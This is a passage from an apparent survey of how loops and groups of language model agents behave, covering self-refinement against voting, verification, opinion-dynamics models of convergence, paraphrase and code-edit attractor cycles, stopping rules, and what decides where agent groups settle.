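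| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 27.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6 | 51.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning Gym, patterns | 42.3 | 49.2 | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate knowledge) | 41.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

This is strong evidence that a loop can beat a vote. The loop's lead on AIME is only one or two of 30 problems, but on HMMT, a harder competition, it is nearly four. The comparison gives both methods the same number of answers but not the same number of tokens, which favours the loop because each of its later calls also reads four full solutions. Self-refinement beat the vote on HMMT with a sixteenth as many answers. The model could write at most about 8,000 tokens per answer, so part of the benefit of revising may come from having more tokens to reason with. On knowledge questions, the vote did slightly better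 than the loop.

The subset size K determines how often the model's subset includes a right solution. Suppose 2 of 16 solutions are right. A single random solution is right 12.5% of the time, while a subset of two contains a right one 24% of the time, and a subset of four 45%. With subsets of four, if the model always picked out a right solution when there was one, about seven of the next 16 would be right. If it copied one of the four at random, the number of right solutions would stay at two on average, as in the chance view. In the experiments, the largest gain came from raising K from 1 to 2, and most tasks gained little beyond 3.

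A larger N makes it more likely that the loop starts with at least one right solution. Venkatraman and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the steps towards the share of problems with at least one right solution among the N. On the mathematics problems that share stayed roughly level, so the loop seems to have worked mostly by spreading right solutions it already had rather than finding new ones. On programming problems the share fell by 6% to 8%, so the loop lost every right solution to some problems. A larger N also takes longer to mix. With K = 4 and ten steps, raising N from 16 to 32 slightly lowered the scores on AIME and games. More steps helped on almost every task, but accuracy on the pattern tasks declined after the fifth.

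### Why checking can be easier than solving

Both loops depend on a model being able to tell a good solution from a bad one that it might have written itself. A model can do this because many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, one substitution is enough to test a proposed root of an equation, even without a method for finding the roots. In the pentagon problem, the model first claimed a minimum of about 74.4. When it checked this claim, it tried the point (10, 10) and found a smaller sum, which refuted the claim. It miscalculated that sum as 70.07, but the correct value, about 71.8, is also below 74.4.

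*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well models judge solution steps with how well they write them, using very difficult mathematics problems. Three models judged every step of their own solutions, which human experts had also marked. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved everything would have scored the same on both, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

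The advantage of checking over answering can vanish for factual questions. A model that misremembers a date can't calculate the right one, and it checks the date against the same memory that produced it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test of Qwen-2 on factual questions that found no gap between checking and answering, as well as cases in which models produce good answers more reliably than they judge them. The paper suggests that both abilities may be near their ceiling for well-known facts. Either way, a loop has little to gain from checking such answers, which may be part of why the vote beat Recursive Self-Aggregation on knowledge questions.

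An unreliable check can also end a loop too early. Liu, Zheng and colleagues analysed a design that accepts a solution once it passes five checks in a row. If a wrong solution passes a single check 80% of the time, it passes all five 33% of the time. They prove that if a wrong solution is at least as likely to pass all five checks as to be fixed after a failed check, a loop that starts with a wrong solution ends with a right one at most half of the time. On their nine hard problems, a version of this design that also gives up after ten failed checks in a row solved two, while the loop that ignored the verdicts solved five.

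The same design works much better with stronger models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok-4 used it to solve five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Checkers outside the model

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available, and found no earlier work in which a model's own prompted feedback was enough for general tasks. In the two-state model, a perfect checker keeps every right answer, so c = 1 and accuracy after t rounds is

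a(t) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ (1 − a(0)).

Accuracy approaches 100% however small r is. If r is 0.10 and accuracy starts at 80%, it reaches 93% after ten rounds. Yang and colleagues confirmed the curve using the known answers as the checker.

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), checkers this good exist only where formal rules decide the matter, as in proof assistants, running programs and games. A system that optimizes hard enough against human raters or language model judges can fool them. The paper also calculates that if a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, picking the highest-scoring of many candidates gives only a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect judge would give. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the fraction was 50.2%.

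Reitich's programming experiment suggests how many correct answers a loop can lose without such a checker. Llama 3.2 revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests, but it could not run the tests itself. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also had material from Mistral to read. A loop that ran the tests after each revision and kept the old program whenever the new one failed would have broken none.

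## Whether the loops settle, and how fast

A loop's accuracy can settle while individual answers keep changing. In the repair view's example with c = 0.95 and r = 0.10, accuracy levels off at 66.7%, but about one answer in fifteen still changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right in each later round.

### What each view predicts

Under the averaging view, disagreement shrinks to λ₂ times its previous size each round, and the group settles on the influence-weighted average of its starting opinions. Agents that stay attached to their first opinions also settle, but on different opinions.

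In the counting model behind the chance view, convergence slows down instead. If five agents start with five counts each and read one another, the difference between two agents' probabilities falls to a half of its starting value after one round, a third after two and a tenth after nine. The agents still draw their answers at random, so the answers can keep changing after the probabilities have settled.

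In Okawa's model, the distance to a stable resting point m* is eventually multiplied by about bJ(1 − m*²) each round. With the slight leaning used earlier, this factor is about 0.77 when bJ is 0.8 and 0.35 when bJ is 1.5, so a strongly conformist group settles faster once it has picked a side. If J is strongly negative, so that each agent avoids the majority, and all agents revise at once, the majority can swap sides every round forever.

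The repair view predicts a speed for accuracy alone, with the distance to the limit shrinking by the factor c − r.

### Twenty agents, eighty rounds

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, separately tested the averaging view's predictions of how fast agents converge and what opinion they converge on. They collected 764 discussions with more than 1.2 million messages, mostly from groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that talked for 80 rounds. The topics were Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo.

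An opening prompt told each agent to impersonate someone who was for, neutral or against. After that, the agent read its own last message, its neighbours' last messages and an instruction on how to weigh them. In the main experiments, "self-confident" agents were told to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.8, and "open-minded" ones 0.6. Most of the networks were random, but a few were rings or fully connected. A separate model, gpt-5-nano, scored every message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to 0–1.

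Disagreement fell as the averaging view predicts. In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the scores fell nearly exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 315 discussions on all topics, it ended at 0.083, or half a step on the seven-point scale. Groups with more connections agreed sooner.

λ₂ implies a halving time of ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds. Yazici and colleagues tested this in further discussions where the self-confident agents' weight on their own opinion varied from 0.65 to 0.90. The average halving times were close to the formula's predictions, which is good evidence for a constant rate of decay and against the counting model, in which decay slows.

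This is weaker evidence that language models average on their own, because the prompts gave them the weights. When the researchers removed the numbers and left only the character descriptions, final disagreement doubled to 0.165.

DeGroot's rule correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against in 32% of cases, about as often as guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time. This test is somewhat crude because the starting stances were random and evenly spread, so the predicted average usually fell near the middle of the scale, and a group that moved clearly to either side counted as a miss.

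A better test is to start the groups with a majority on one side, as Yazici and colleagues did in another 150 discussions. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could end up against it. On veganism, the groups drifted towards support.

### The right speed and the wrong destination

Speed depends on the differences between agents, while the destination depends on what they have in common. Suppose each agent averages by DeGroot's rule and then moves a small fraction e of the way towards v, the model's own leaning on the topic:

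x(t + 1) = (1 − e) W x(t) + e v.

The pull is the same for every agent, so it hardly affects how quickly they approach one another. Disagreement is multiplied by (1 − e)λ₂ each round instead of λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.8 and e = 0.03, the halving time falls from 3.1 rounds to 2.7, which would be hard to see in a plot of noisy averages. But the pull acts in all 80 rounds, so the starting opinions' share of the result falls to 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%, and the group ends up close to v almost regardless of where it started.

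Such a pull could easily have arisen in this experiment, because the instruction to love or hate Bitcoin appeared only in the opening prompt, while the model's own leaning could affect every message.

A constant scoring bias could explain only part of the mismatch. If gpt-5-nano read every message about Bitcoin as slightly more negative than it was, all the scores would shift by the same amount, changing where the groups appeared to settle but not how fast they got there. That shift can't explain groups that started with favourable scores and finished with unfavourable ones, because the same model scored both the start and the end of the discussion.

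An agent that weighs strong arguments on both sides can get the same sentiment score as one with no opinion, and two opponents of Bitcoin can get the same score when one objects to fraud and the other to electricity use. Agents may also converge on a polite, balanced tone before they converge on a position. Yazici and colleagues averaged each agent's last ten scores to get its final opinion, so an agent that swung between 0.4 and 0.6 would look settled at 0.5.

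### Groups that stall

Agents can come within half a step of one another more easily than they can agree exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. A run succeeded if all agents held the same number, that number was among the starting proposals, and two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

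Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds, and most of the others ran out of time. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8-billion one in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. Leaving out the warning raised the larger model's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved the time it needed.

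The task is awkward for agents that average, since the mean of several numbers is rarely one of them. Still, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports the idea that the agents' way of updating is at fault. It reports that prompted agents fail to agree in cases where classical algorithms would, and that using such an algorithm to filter the values the agents use restores consensus when every agent reads every other.

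Agents have a firmer basis for agreement when a question has a right answer. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran groups made up of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The groups converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on grade-school word problems, 2.3 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and 4.1 on AIME.

### Texts that drift towards a resting point

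A loop that passes on a summary or a draft may not produce a number or option to compare between rounds. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, therefore tracked four properties of the text: toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. In each chain, a model rephrased, continued or took inspiration from a human-written text, then passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, 50 times in all. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, and ran every combination five times.

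To find where a property was heading, they fitted a straight line across the chains:

value at the end = I + s × value at the start.

If a second chain of the same length started from the first chain's final value, the same line would apply again. The value stops changing where the line gives a final value equal to the starting value. This point is called an attractor. Its position is I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s, the share of the remaining distance to it that one chain covers.

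Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after one chain, 0.34 after two and 0.44 after three.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it soon fell to almost nothing. The "continue" task had stronger attractors than "take inspiration", which had stronger ones than "rephrase". As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone and found by eye that they matched the texts at step 50.

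The method can miss attractors because a single line allows only one, whereas positivity split into two clusters with the Llama 3 models. Noise also makes attractors look stronger than they are. If a classifier overrates a text's toxicity because of an odd phrase, the score will drop as soon as a model rewords that phrase, even if there is no attractor.

### Paraphrases that alternate

A text's tone and length can stay steady while its wording keeps changing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. Although a sentence can be reworded in many ways, the models tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then that it "serves as a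 safeguard" again.

The researchers measured this by comparing each version with the one two steps earlier:

τ = 1 − the average edit distance between T(i) and T(i − 2).

Edit distance here is the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other, so τ = 1 means that every second version is identical. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, which indicates near-repeats. A text that had stopped changing would also have τ = 1, so the evidence for a cycle is that versions one step apart differed more than versions two steps apart.

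This probably happens because paraphrasing is reversible. The model has to change the text, and the most natural rewording of version B is often version A. Translating back and forth gave a similar cycle, with a τ of 0.87. When Wang, Li and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and told it to avoid both that and the current one, the cycle grew to three steps.

The cycle persisted when the researchers switched randomly between four prompts, switched between four models, or raised the temperature. Swapping words around in 5% of the text after each step weakened it, with τ falling from 0.77 to 0.62. The set-up itself favoured repetition, because at each step the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates. Picking one at random reduced the cycling.

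Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared successive texts by meaning instead, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rewrote a sentence about music 50 times. When the prompt asked for slightly more fluent wording with exactly the same meaning, the sentence's embeddings settled into one region after about 20 rounds and did not cycle. By then, the sentence's similarity to the original had fallen to about 0.75. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it is more an illustration than a test, but it suggests that wording can alternate while meaning stays nearly constant.

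### Program edits

Form can be separated from detail more sharply in programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models edit a short program 300 times. The program was written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid edit, so nothing rewarded better programs. They counted the distinct programs in each chain of edits and the distinct skeletons, which are the programs with details such as "left" or "right" blanked out.

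With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 wordings of the instruction, 87% of chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Random edits to the same programs produced about 143 skeletons and 270 programs per chain, so the language allowed far more variety than most chains showed. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026), GPT-5.1 refactored 230 snippets of ordinary Java code five times for readability. It left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. The data only partly support the paper's conclusion that different versions of a snippet converge on a common form. Similarity to the originals rose slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.87, for versions with meaningless names, but fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 for versions without comments.

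The instruction had a large effect in all of these studies:

| Instruction | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make the sentence more fluent, keep its meaning | Tacheny | Meaning settled |
| Make the code more readable | Peitek and colleagues | Mostly settled by round 5 |
| Improve the code's comments | Peitek and colleagues | Mostly settled after round 1 |
| Improve the code's names | Peitek and colleagues | Kept renaming, in about 20% of lines per round |
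| Paraphrase the text | Wang, Li and colleagues | Alternated between two versions |
| Apply a small mutation to the program | Gurkan and colleagues | Cycled: 52 programs, 1.7 skeletons on average |
| Include exploratory modifications | Gurkan and colleagues | Kept exploring: 269 programs, 140 skeletons |
| Summarize the text, then negate its main idea | Tacheny | Never settled |

Loops seem to settle when a finished text, such as a fluent sentence or readable code, satisfies the instruction. If the instruction demands a change every time, the loop can't settle, and it cycles if small changes are enough or wanders if larger ones are needed. This is only a rough guide, because Gurkan and colleagues found that prompts with nearly the same meaning could lead to very different behavior, and that the choice of model also mattered. In a single chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs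 and 1 skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301 programs and 225 skeletons.

Open-ended instructions led to more exploration here but to stronger attractors in the telephone game. These results are compatible because a chain can produce a new text at every step while its tone converges.

### When to stop

A loop that stops only when the text stops changing may never end if it enters a paraphrase cycle. Comparing each version with the last two or three would detect the cycle, but comparing only the answers, not the wording, is usually better.

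Even then, one round of agreement is weak evidence that a group has settled. Ruan and colleagues describe a group whose majority answer was 17 in one round and 13, the right answer, in the next. To filter out such brief majorities, their rule accepts an answer only after enough agents have given it in several consecutive rounds. Together with their other engineering, the rule cut waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 while keeping accuracy within 2.5% of the alternatives.

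Requiring repeated agreement doesn't filter out stable errors. In the flight example, a rule that required three agents to agree for two rounds in a row would have accepted 11:00. Ruan and colleagues prove that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, but they assume that an agent always does at least as well as the best solution it reads. That assumption didn't hold for Reitich's Llama, which lost accuracy after reading Mistral's solutions.

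Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often models agree on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answered questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of one another's responses. Of the 1,963 questions on which they first disagreed, 23.9% ended in a unanimous wrong answer. When the loop stopped early because all three models agreed, the answer was right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% in law.

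Their alternative averages the agents' stated probabilities, keeps every option above a threshold, and stops only when one option is left. They set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the right option survives about 95% of the time in any given round. That guarantee does not cover a loop whose stopping round depends on the agents' output. Early stops on law questions were 90.0% accurate under this rule, but it resolved only 6.2% of law questions and left the rest to a person.

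In the final round, the method flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Simply requiring an average probability of 0.95 for the top option did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

A stopping rule mainly saves computation. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* claims only that benefit for its statistical test, which relies on a judge's score of how closely the agents agree. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained both to end a debate and to choose the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B agents, the system scored 67.2% on MMLU when the model did both, but 62.4% when the model only ended the debate and a majority vote chose the answer.

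The wording can nearly settle while the answer still changes, since replacing 12:00 with 11:00 alters only one character. To track both, an experimenter can extract each agent's answer after every round and record how often it changes, along with the edit distance from the current text to each of the previous two. Rerunning the next round several times from the same point would show whether an unchanged answer is stable or stayed the same by chance. For a memo or a summary, the experimenter can use each version to answer the same list of factual questions, then compare the answers.

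## What decides where a group of agents settles

Yazici and colleagues' agents converged at about the speed that averaging predicts, but often not on the opinion it predicts. Four things could decide where a group ends up: its starting opinions and topology, chance, the model's own leaning, or the truth. They are easy to confuse because they often favor the same outcome. If a group starts out mostly right, runs on a model that leans toward the right answer, and ends up right, any of the four could be the reason.

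Researchers can separate them by choosing the starting opinions. Suppose a statement is true, but a model asked alone gives it a probability of only 0.2. The researchers build groups from copies of that model and assign each agent a starting opinion.

| What decides the outcome | Agents start at 0.5 on average | Agents start at 0.7 on average | Start at 0.5, but with a model that leans to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
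| Starting opinions (equal influence) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance | Varies, 0.5 on average | Varies, 0.7 on average | Varies, 0.5 on average |
| The model's own leaning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The truth | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Chance matters most in small groups. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, five agents that start with three counts out of five for the right answer have a 60% chance of being right. Across many repeated discussions, the final chance still averages 60%, but with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. In larger groups, these differences mostly cancel out. The other causes can also combine. Above Okawa's threshold, for example, the leaning fixes two possible end points, and the starting majority can decide which one the group reaches.

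### A hidden anchor

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add a term to the averaging rule. Each agent is pulled towards the agent it reads and also towards a fixed opinion of its own, its anchor, which it may never state:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + α (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + βᵢ (bᵢ − xᵢ(t)).

Here xᵢ is the probability that agent i gives to an answer, xⱼ is that of the agent it reads, and bᵢ is the anchor. α and βᵢ set how strongly agent i is pulled toward xⱼ and bᵢ. The rule becomes DeGroot's when βᵢ = 0, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule when the anchor is the agent's own first opinion. But an anchor can lie outside the range of the starting opinions. With α = 0.2 and βᵢ = 0.34, an agent at 0.60 that reads a neighbour at 0.50 and has an anchor at 0.90 moves to 0.68, which is higher than either agent's opinion.

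The anchor can be worked out from how an agent's opinion changes. Suppose an agent's neighbour always agrees with it, so that only the anchor moves it. It rises by 0.12 when it is at 0.5 and by 0.04 when it is at 0.7. The pull weakens by 0.08 over a distance of 0.2, so βᵢ is 0.4, and it would vanish at 0.8, which is therefore the anchor. With real neighbours, Pokharel and Dantu rewrite the rule as

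change in xᵢ = α (xⱼ − xᵢ) − βᵢ xᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = βᵢ bᵢ.

Ordinary least squares estimates α, βᵢ and gᵢ, and dividing gᵢ by βᵢ gives the anchor. When βᵢ is close to zero, small estimation errors become large errors in the anchor.

Pokharel and Dantu tested the rule on ten medical cases. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring, so that each read its own last answer and that of one other agent. In every round, each copy listed the five most likely of 42 diseases, with probabilities. They ran a five-round discussion three times for each case, fitted each rule to two of the three runs, and used it to predict the opinion changes in the third.

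| Share of variance explained on unseen runs | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The anchor clearly helps with Llama and makes no real difference with Qwen. For gpt-oss, the negative value means the rule predicted worse than guessing the average change every time. On the runs used for fitting, the anchor rule explained 0.61 to 0.86 of the variance for all three models, which shows how easily a rule with this many free parameters can fit noise.

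Llama also exceeded a limit shared by all the averaging rules, which never raise an agent's probability above the highest starting value. In 77% of its runs, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above that value, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. With a margin of only 0.02, the figure was about 75% for all three models, but random variation alone could produce that. If the three starting values and fifteen later ones were all random draws from the same distribution, the highest would come after the start 83% of the time.

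Leaving the starting range didn't make Llama more accurate. Its groups favoured the correct disease in 13 of 30 runs, against 17 of 30 for each of the other models. It's unclear whether the anchor is the model's own leaning. The agents gave their first answers alone, yet Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 outside the range of those answers. Perhaps Llama becomes more confident whenever someone asks it again, with or without a neighbour. A control in which the agents reconsidered alone would have tested this.

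### Small drifts that add up

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single exchanges rather than whole discussions. The study covered eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 45 claims: 15 true, 15 false but widely believed, and 15 uncertain. In each test, the chat history showed the model already giving its confidence in a claim, such as 35%. The model then read another participant's estimate and gave a new one. Dhayalkar calculated the new estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible number, which avoids the randomness of sampling. Combining seven starting estimates, seven peer estimates and four wordings, plus a control without a peer, gave 73,080 measurements.

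The realized weight is how far the agent moved, as a share of its distance from the peer:

w = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate).

Suppose an agent at 0.50 reads a peer at 0.80, and w is the agent's move as a fraction of the gap between them. If the agent moves to 0.59, w is 0.3, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.86, past the peer, w is 1.2. If it moves to 0.44, away from the peer, w is −0.2. Averaging with non-negative weights can't produce the last two moves.

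Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of new estimates fell outside the range between the two old ones, and 5% to 24% of realized weights were negative. The weights cover only pairs that disagreed by at least 0.30, because dividing by a small gap gives unstable results. Much of this may not be due to the peer, since models also change their estimates when simply asked to reconsider. The share of new estimates that moved outside the range and in the opposite direction to this solo change was 4% to 13% for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest.

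The drift is the average change in the two agents' mean when each reads the other. Equal averaging leaves the mean where it was, so its drift is zero. If every step instead raises the group's mean by d, then after T steps it is

m(T) = min(1, m(0) + T d).

With d = 0.01, a group that starts at 0.3 nears certainty after 70 steps and one that starts at 0.1 does so after 90, so the starting opinion affects only how long the group takes to get there.

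This formula assumes that the drift never weakens. When a group is pulled towards a fixed opinion, the drift shrinks as the group gets closer. If each step covers 2% of the remaining distance to 0.8, a group at 0.3 also rises by 0.01 at first, but it reaches only 0.68 after 70 steps and never passes 0.8. A small drift therefore shows which way a group is moving, but not where it will stop.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated groups on two false claims |
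|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Mostly believed |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Mostly believed |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected |

The last column comes from simulations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Running real models at that scale would have cost too much, so each simulated agent looked up its next estimate in the table of measured exchanges. Groups built from four of the eight models came to treat the false claims as true, but the simulations used only two, that people use just 10% of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A single drift figure can be misleading for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, whose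 estimates drifted slightly downward over all 15 false claims but whose groups drifted upward on these two.

Real groups of twelve agents gave similar results after eight rounds. On the same two claims, groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents ended at 0.73, groups of Gemma 3 agents at 0.79 and groups of Llama agents at 0.14.

The simulations covered 27 networks, from disconnected to densely connected, and the topology explained almost none of the variation in the final mean. This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems, because averaging also ends close to the plain mean of the starting opinions under almost any topology if those opinions are assigned at random to 10,000 agents and no agent dominates.

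A better test of averaging is how much the starting mean affects the final mean. Under averaging, raising the starting mean by 0.1 should raise the final mean by 0.1. In the simulations, the final mean hardly moved for the two smallest Qwen models or for Llama, and it rose by only 0.02 to 0.05 for four others. Only Qwen2.5-3B stayed close to averaging, because its drift was too small to outweigh averaging within 30 rounds. In the real groups, changing the topology moved the final estimate on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

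The wording of the messages also affected where groups settled. With the same networks and starting opinions, Qwen2.5-3B's simulated groups ended at 0.30 on average when peers sounded certain and at 0.61 when they sounded unsure. Adding stubborn agents that held the true position at 0.95 had less effect on the mean. Even when they made up a tenth of the group, they moved it by at most 0.15, though they often prevented consensus. Under pure averaging, they would eventually have brought everyone to their position, but here the drift counteracted their influence in every round.

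### What the frontier models do

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) tested much stronger models and first measured how strongly one agent responds to another. This coupling gain is the slope of an agent's new opinion against its neighbour's stated opinion. With a gain of 0.2, an agent moves two points higher when its neighbour's opinion is ten points higher. The gains were 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. In a check on DeepSeek and Claude, a number not attributed to anyone had nearly the same effect, so the gain seems to measure a response to evidence in general rather than to other agents.

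Yang then started groups at different average opinions and compared the final averages. If agents stay partly attached to their first opinions and also feel a pull towards the model's own answer p, the final mean is

m* = (1 − κ) m(0) + κ p, with κ = η / (1 − γ),

where γ is the coupling gain and η is the strength of the pull in each round. Agents pass the pull on to one another, which is why a higher gain makes it count for more. With γ = 0.4 and η = 0.12, κ is 0.2, so a group that starts at 30 on a scale of 100 and leans towards 80 ends at 40. A slope of 1 between the starting and final means indicates averaging, and a slope of 0 means that the start has no influence.

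On debatable topics, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models tested settled almost exactly at their starting average, with final means within 1.5 points of it. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the mean for Claude's and GPT-5.5's groups fell by 46 points, from about 48 to nearly zero. It fell by 18 points for DeepSeek's groups and did not change for Gemini's.

Zero is also the bottom of the scale, which could distort the result, so Yang added facts with higher right answers that groups could approach from above or below. The table shows the slopes, and its headings give the right answers in percent.

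| Slope of final on starting mean | Earth's surface covered by water (71) | Water in the human body (60) | Oxygen in the air (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen's groups reached the right answer wherever they started. DeepSeek's and Gemini's groups ended about where they began on the question about the Earth's water, although both models can surely answer it correctly.

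*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) concluded that agents have a strong inherent bias towards accurate information, which leads groups to a consensus in line with science. But Yang's groups moved that way only on settled facts, and only with some models. On those facts the true answer was also the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether the groups moved towards it because it was true or because the model already favoured it.

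### Adding a shared leaning to the rule

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules on the same discussions, in which groups of 30 agents wrote social media posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The rules combined averaging, attachment to the first opinion, extra attention to like-minded neighbours, and a bias term that pulls every agent towards the same fixed opinion.

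Only the bias term, a fixed opinion shared by all agents, improved the predictions much. Adding it to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama, 56% to 66% for Qwen, and about 14% to 85% for Gemma, depending on the topic. In the full rule, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of four opinions: its current one (0.60 to 0.70), its neighbours' (0.004 to 0.17), its first one (at most 0.04) and the shared fixed one (0.17 to 0.37). Only the last two determine the long-run mean, because the others carry forward opinions already in the group. For Llama on vaccines, their weights are 0.035 and 0.261, so the first opinions make up about 12% of the final mean. That share is almost the same for Llama on gun control and smaller for every other combination of model and topic.

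In several cases, a rule that ignored an agent's neighbours predicted about as well as the full rule. But the bias term may reflect more than the model's leaning. Probine and colleagues scored each first opinion from the sentence that assigned it, such as "completely opposed", and later opinions from the agent's posts. If a post scores higher than a bare statement of the same view, the bias term absorbs the difference. They acknowledge that the term can also include effects of the prompts and of how they measured stance.

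Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the model's own leaning. They had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements and asked each agent for its opinion on both the statement and its negation. Asking about both exposes a model that tends to agree with anything, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Opinions usually moved to a fixed point within a round or two, often close to the opinion the model gave when asked alone. For the four smaller open models, the pull toward this point was generally the strongest influence. For GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's influence was at least as strong, although these two models changed their opinions least overall.

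### Why the studies disagree

The topic explains part of the disagreement. Averaging fitted several models well in He and colleagues' discussions of the invented Noah, about whom the models had no prior leaning. Yang's frontier models also averaged on debatable questions and moved away from their starting point mainly on settled facts. The stronger the models' prior leaning on a topic, the less their starting opinions determine where the group settles.

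Model size explains less, and the differences between model families are too large for it to be a reliable guide. Probine and colleagues' small models followed a shared leaning even on contested topics, as we would expect if weaker models respond less to one another. But in Dhayalkar's simulations Qwen2.5-3B rejected the false claims that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, and in Yang's tests GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved in opposite ways.

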